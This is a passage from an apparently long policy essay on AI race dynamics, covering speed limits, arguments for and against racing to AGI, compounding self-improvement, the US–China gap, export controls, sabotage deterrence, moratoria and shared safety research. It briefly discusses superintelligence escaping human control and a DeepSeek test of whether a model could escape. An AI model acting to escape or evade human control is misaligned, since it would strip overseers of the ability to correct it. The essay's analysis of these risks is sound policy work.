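| Both stop for six weeks | Month 16.5 | Month 11.5 |
| Neither may advance more than 2 points a month | Month 15 | Month 25 |

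An equal pause delays A and its rival by the same amount, so it doesn't change who reaches AGI first. A speed limit doesn't delay A, and it means A finishes ten months ahead of its rival instead of five months behind. A leader with a faster rival behind it therefore has a selfish reason to support a speed limit, and the rival has a reason to suspect the leader's motives.

However, Amodei's limit would apply only to AI that improves AI. The company with the best automated researchers would give up the most, and that could easily be the leader. Anthropic said in the autumn that AI was already speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Self-interest is also a poor test of whether a proposal is right, because a rule that made AGI safer might well help the company that suggested it.

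Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said of Anthropic's June proposal that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The companies' incentives support some scepticism. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and they will have to outdo their competitors to earn it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, argued that the companies could simply stop using their computing power to improve their models.

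Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, argued for the same position with hypothetical numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when another company does, Anthropic should keep going if the others won't stop, while asking for rules that would slow everyone down.

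The calculation works only if Anthropic really is the safer company, and its rivals may make the same calculation about themselves.

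## Is speeding up the best answer to a faster rival?

The argument that Anthropic should keep going because its rivals would do worse resembles one in foreign policy, that the United States should race to AGI because China might otherwise get there first. Aschenbrenner made the foreign policy argument at length in 2024. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). When AI company leaders asked for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, worries about authoritarian states.

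### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, find four premises behind it.

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is already racing or probably will.

If all four are true, a country that holds back alone hands the lead to its rival. On safety, supporters of racing argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research too, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Aschenbrenner also argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it when it needs more time for alignment.

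Katzke and Futerman give an example of the reasoning for racing, although they reject its conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival will then race, because racing halves the risk.

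The choice reverses if the chance that China goes ahead is below 10% or the chance of losing control is above 20%. The example also assumes that racing removes the danger from China altogether and doesn't affect China's decisions. Much of the dispute is about whether those assumptions hold.

### Would the first AGI be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere. The superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can't easily be forced to submit.

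Experts disagree about whether AI could do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

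The size of the lead matters too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. The leading country also has to turn better AI into better weapons, and it needs factories to make large numbers of drones, however good its designs are.

These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive if AI progressed steadily. Supporters of racing can reply that progress won't be steady once AI does most of the research.

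### Why compounding speed matters

In the earlier example, Projects A and B gained a fixed number of percentage points each month. With recursive self-improvement, progress can compound instead. Suppose A starts at capability 2 and doubles every six months, while B starts at 1 and doubles every four.

| Month | A's capability | B's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
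| 18 | 16 | 22.6 |
| 24 | 32 | 64 |

After 12 months, A has doubled twice and B three times, so they are level. After 24 months, B is twice as capable as A, and that ratio doubles every year. A bigger head start wouldn't help A for long. If A had started at 4 instead of 2, B would still have caught up in month 24.

Each project's doubling time is constant in this example. If better AI also shortens the doubling time, a lead that stays the same in months can become much larger in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same path, two months apart. The leader's capability takes four months to go from 2 to 4, two more months to reach 8, one more to reach 16 and another half a month to reach 32. When the leader reaches 4, it is 1.4 times as capable as the laggard. When it reaches 32, three and a half months later, it is still two months ahead but nearly five times as capable.

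Several things could prevent this. AI researchers still need chips and electricity, and they have to wait for experiments to finish. The easiest improvements may also come first. If each doubling takes more research than the last, the doubling time can lengthen even as the researchers improve, which makes it easier for a laggard to catch up.

The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That was when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. The trend therefore became steeper once but didn't keep getting steeper. (A point on the index has no natural size, so a straight line doesn't prove that AI's usefulness is growing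 steadily.)

Another Epoch comparison suggests that progress may have sped up in 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points, rather than four. But scores jump when new models are released, which can distort these averages.

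Even a real intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive advantage, because a project can use a superintelligence against its rivals only if it can control the system. A leap sudden enough to make finishing first decisive would also leave the least time to work out how to do that, which Katzke and Futerman consider the central irony of racing.

### How copying shortens a lead

A laggard can skip some of the leader's work by reading published methods, hiring people who know the unpublished ones, or using distillation, which means training its model on answers from a better model. It can also steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes couldn't get them to level 4 or 5.

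Copying helps a laggard most when it is far behind, and less as it catches up. Copying alone can't take it past the leader, so anyone who assumes that a copying rival will keep up its speed may wrongly predict that it will overtake. Racing by the leader also speeds up such a rival, because it gives the rival a better model to copy sooner.

### Is China a faster rival?

Chinese models were gaining on American ones for much of 2026, but nobody has shown that Chinese models took the lead. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

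Other estimates measure the gap in performance.

- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. China Daily is a state newspaper.

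Stanford and Bloomberg measured the gap differently, so their figures of 2.7% in April and 9% in May don't show that it jumped. Bloomberg's own figures are comparable with each other, and they show China catching up.

The gap shrank when GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, reached the top of a global ranking for AI that writes software largely on its own. In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, which a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst took as a sign that Z.AI's success was not a one-off. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3 ranked third on an independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot chose to publish. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal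 use.

China also has more than one project. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese company falls behind, another may take its place, so an American company still has to watch the others after pulling ahead of one.

A fast rival may not be racing for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the Chinese government is. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk in public as if it were trying to get there first. They add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which stand to benefit. The US Air Force also stood to benefit when it gave high estimates of Soviet missiles.

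This evidence does less to rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union denied for years that it had tried to land people on the Moon, so its public statements would have misled anyone who relied on them. Still, a country that starts racing because its rival might be racing in secret could repeat the mistake of the missile gap.

### Does racing make the rival race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the usual argument for racing overstates its rewards. They lower the payoff from 2 points to 1 when both sides race, because a race is so dangerous, and from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

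| This side's choice | Points if the rival holds back | Points if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with their numbers, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races, so the table alone doesn't give it a reason to hold back.

Their case also depends on the claim that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country does. Racing is then worth 1 point, and holding back is worth 3 points multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back too. Holding back is better if that chance is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

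Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is worth much more than that. They describe a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation makes the order clear.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50% sure.

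They rate a race so badly partly because it could start a war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China doesn't realise how important superintelligence is, in which case the United States has little reason to race.
- The United States hides how close it is, which would be difficult when a project needs enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers.
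- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means that the race is close.

Aschenbrenner's healthy lead has a serious problem, because a lead long enough to leave much time for safety work might also provoke an attack. Theft creates a similar dilemma, because a rival will keep up if it can steal the leader's models but may turn to force if it can't.

Supporters of racing can find a partial reply in history. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union built its own instead of attacking. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over AI. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would be reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed country over work that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think the risk would grow if one side's AI was visibly improving itself, and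 they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Winning could also be dangerous for the winner's own citizens. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over the rest of their country as over foreign rivals, which would make a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Aschenbrenner hopes that America's checks and balances would prevent this, but they work slowly and in public, and a race encourages speed and secrecy.

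Racing also undermines the claim that faster progress helps safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a project that will carry on regardless of the results.

Speeding up is therefore the best answer only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The rival has to be going ahead regardless and be close enough for extra speed to change who wins, and the project needs a good chance of controlling what it builds. A country that isn't sure these conditions hold has reason to look at its other options first.

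| Option | What it needs | Does it work against a secret rival? | Could it make the rival hurry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the rival's chips | Control of the supply and knowledge of who uses it | Partly | Yes, though with fewer chips |
| Threaten sabotage | Good intelligence and a credible threat | Rarely | Yes |
| Agree to slow down | Inspections that both sides accept | Only if inspectors can find it | Mainly before the agreement starts |
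| Merge the projects | Shared control | No, if it stays outside | Yes, if it is left out |
| Share safety research | Methods that work on other projects' AI | Yes | Possibly |

### Slowing the rival with export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule began requiring licences for large amounts of this computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic were also getting better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the efforts against distillation as a simultaneous clampdown on methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

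Both measures seem to be having an effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but didn't, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until at least early 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

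A change like that could decide a race. If B's doubling time in the example above went from four months to eight, B would never catch A. But releases and doublings aren't the same thing, and companies can adapt. While its flagship was late, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times the size. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

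Export controls can slow a secret project even if nobody knows how far along it is. But officials have to know who is using the chips, which is hard when companies rent them through other companies. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, one firm ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese company Alibaba.

The controls could also make a rival more determined. A company that expects to lose access soon has a reason to train as much as it can beforehand, and a government that sees the controls as an attack may fear an American victory more. In the Armstrong model, this could cancel the benefit. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and export controls lengthen the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.75, the leader's safety level falls back to 0.4.

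The leader has to use the extra time for safety, too. Amodei wants to combine export controls with a slower pace at home and talks with China. Without the slower pace, the controls would only help the United States win by a larger margin. American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

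### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a different way to stop a race, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence, others could sabotage the project secretly, attack it openly over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build one.

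They think that states already have the means and motive to sabotage one another's projects, and that careful planning could turn this vulnerability into stable deterrence. They say they aren't advocating attacks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take deterrence seriously because it could gain time for safety research, but they doubt that it would last. It could hold back the largest data centres, but chips and algorithms would keep improving until a project no longer needed such large ones. They also note that even in wartime, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If AI projects became well protected, states might be left with only the threat of missiles.

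Other critics they cite, including David Abecassis and the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, have questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. It depends on each state believing that the others consider superintelligence dangerous enough to attack over. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't expect an attack, so the threat won't deter it.

A secret project is the hardest case, because a state can't threaten what it doesn't know about. Wrongly suspecting a project may be worse than missing one. If a rival starts hiding its work, a state might bomb an ordinary data centre in the belief that it was training a superintelligence. The Allies remained suspicious of Germany for months after their spies had found no atomic bomb project.

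The threat could also make a rival hurry. A project is most vulnerable just before it succeeds, since a finished superintelligence might be able to protect it. If its leaders expect an attack like those in *Intelligence Rising*, they have a reason to skip tests to shorten that period, or to split the work among several hidden sites.

### Agreeing to slow down together

Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But even if both sides would rather hold back than race, they need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but the state may refuse inspections that would also show them how to attack it. According to work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, agreements are easiest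 when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions. It would need some of the largest data centres in the world, which satellites can see, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further checks. The checks wouldn't have to be perfect, since a state in their example should hold back even if it is only modestly confident that the other will too.

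Their first condition looks doubtful in late 2026. The projects closest to AGI belong to companies that sell AI to the public, and satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Someone would have to look inside, which again raises the conflict between inspection and security. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking would also become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

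A secret project could evade an agreement for the same reasons, though its large data centres and its own employees might still reveal it. An agreement can also cause a rush before it takes effect. In October 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out a burst of nuclear tests just before they suspended testing. A limit on training AI could cause the same kind of rush if governments announced it months in advance.

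The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to slow down. In September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account of the meeting called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without explaining them. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other.

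Thorbecke sees more progress in Chinese companies. According to one analysis she cites, developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Tencent then published an 81-page report that included tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek paid a third party to examine whether one of its models could escape human control. China's latest official AI safety framework, from September, also covers loss of control. These steps weaken the claim that China would never care about the danger, though they don't prove that it would keep an agreement.

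Competition law is another obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law is meant to stop companies from limiting supply to raise prices, and a promise by several AI companies to release models later could look similar. Companies can share safety methods with less legal risk, but they would probably want a law or explicit government permission before agreeing to limit their speed. A U.S. law would not bind companies in China.

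### Merging projects and sharing safety research

Two projects that merge no longer have to race each other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, so combining them should shift resources back towards safety. Some writers go further and propose giving all the most advanced AI research to one international organisation. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

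An AI merger would raise the same question of who gives up what first. The leader would have to share its best work with a rival that might leave and use it. A single project would also concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. If it kept everything on one site, an enemy could stop it with one attack.

A merger does nothing about a secret rival that stays outside it. If American projects merged and left China out, China might give up or hurry, depending on how far behind it believed it was.

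Sharing safety research requires much less trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think that cooperation on safety research might succeed even if all other cooperation fails, and one country can start by publishing its own research.

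Researchers in a secret project can also read a published method without revealing that the project exists. But using the method takes time, which a project that fears being overtaken may be unwilling to give up. Stafford and colleagues showed that better safety methods can also tempt a laggard to deploy something it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.
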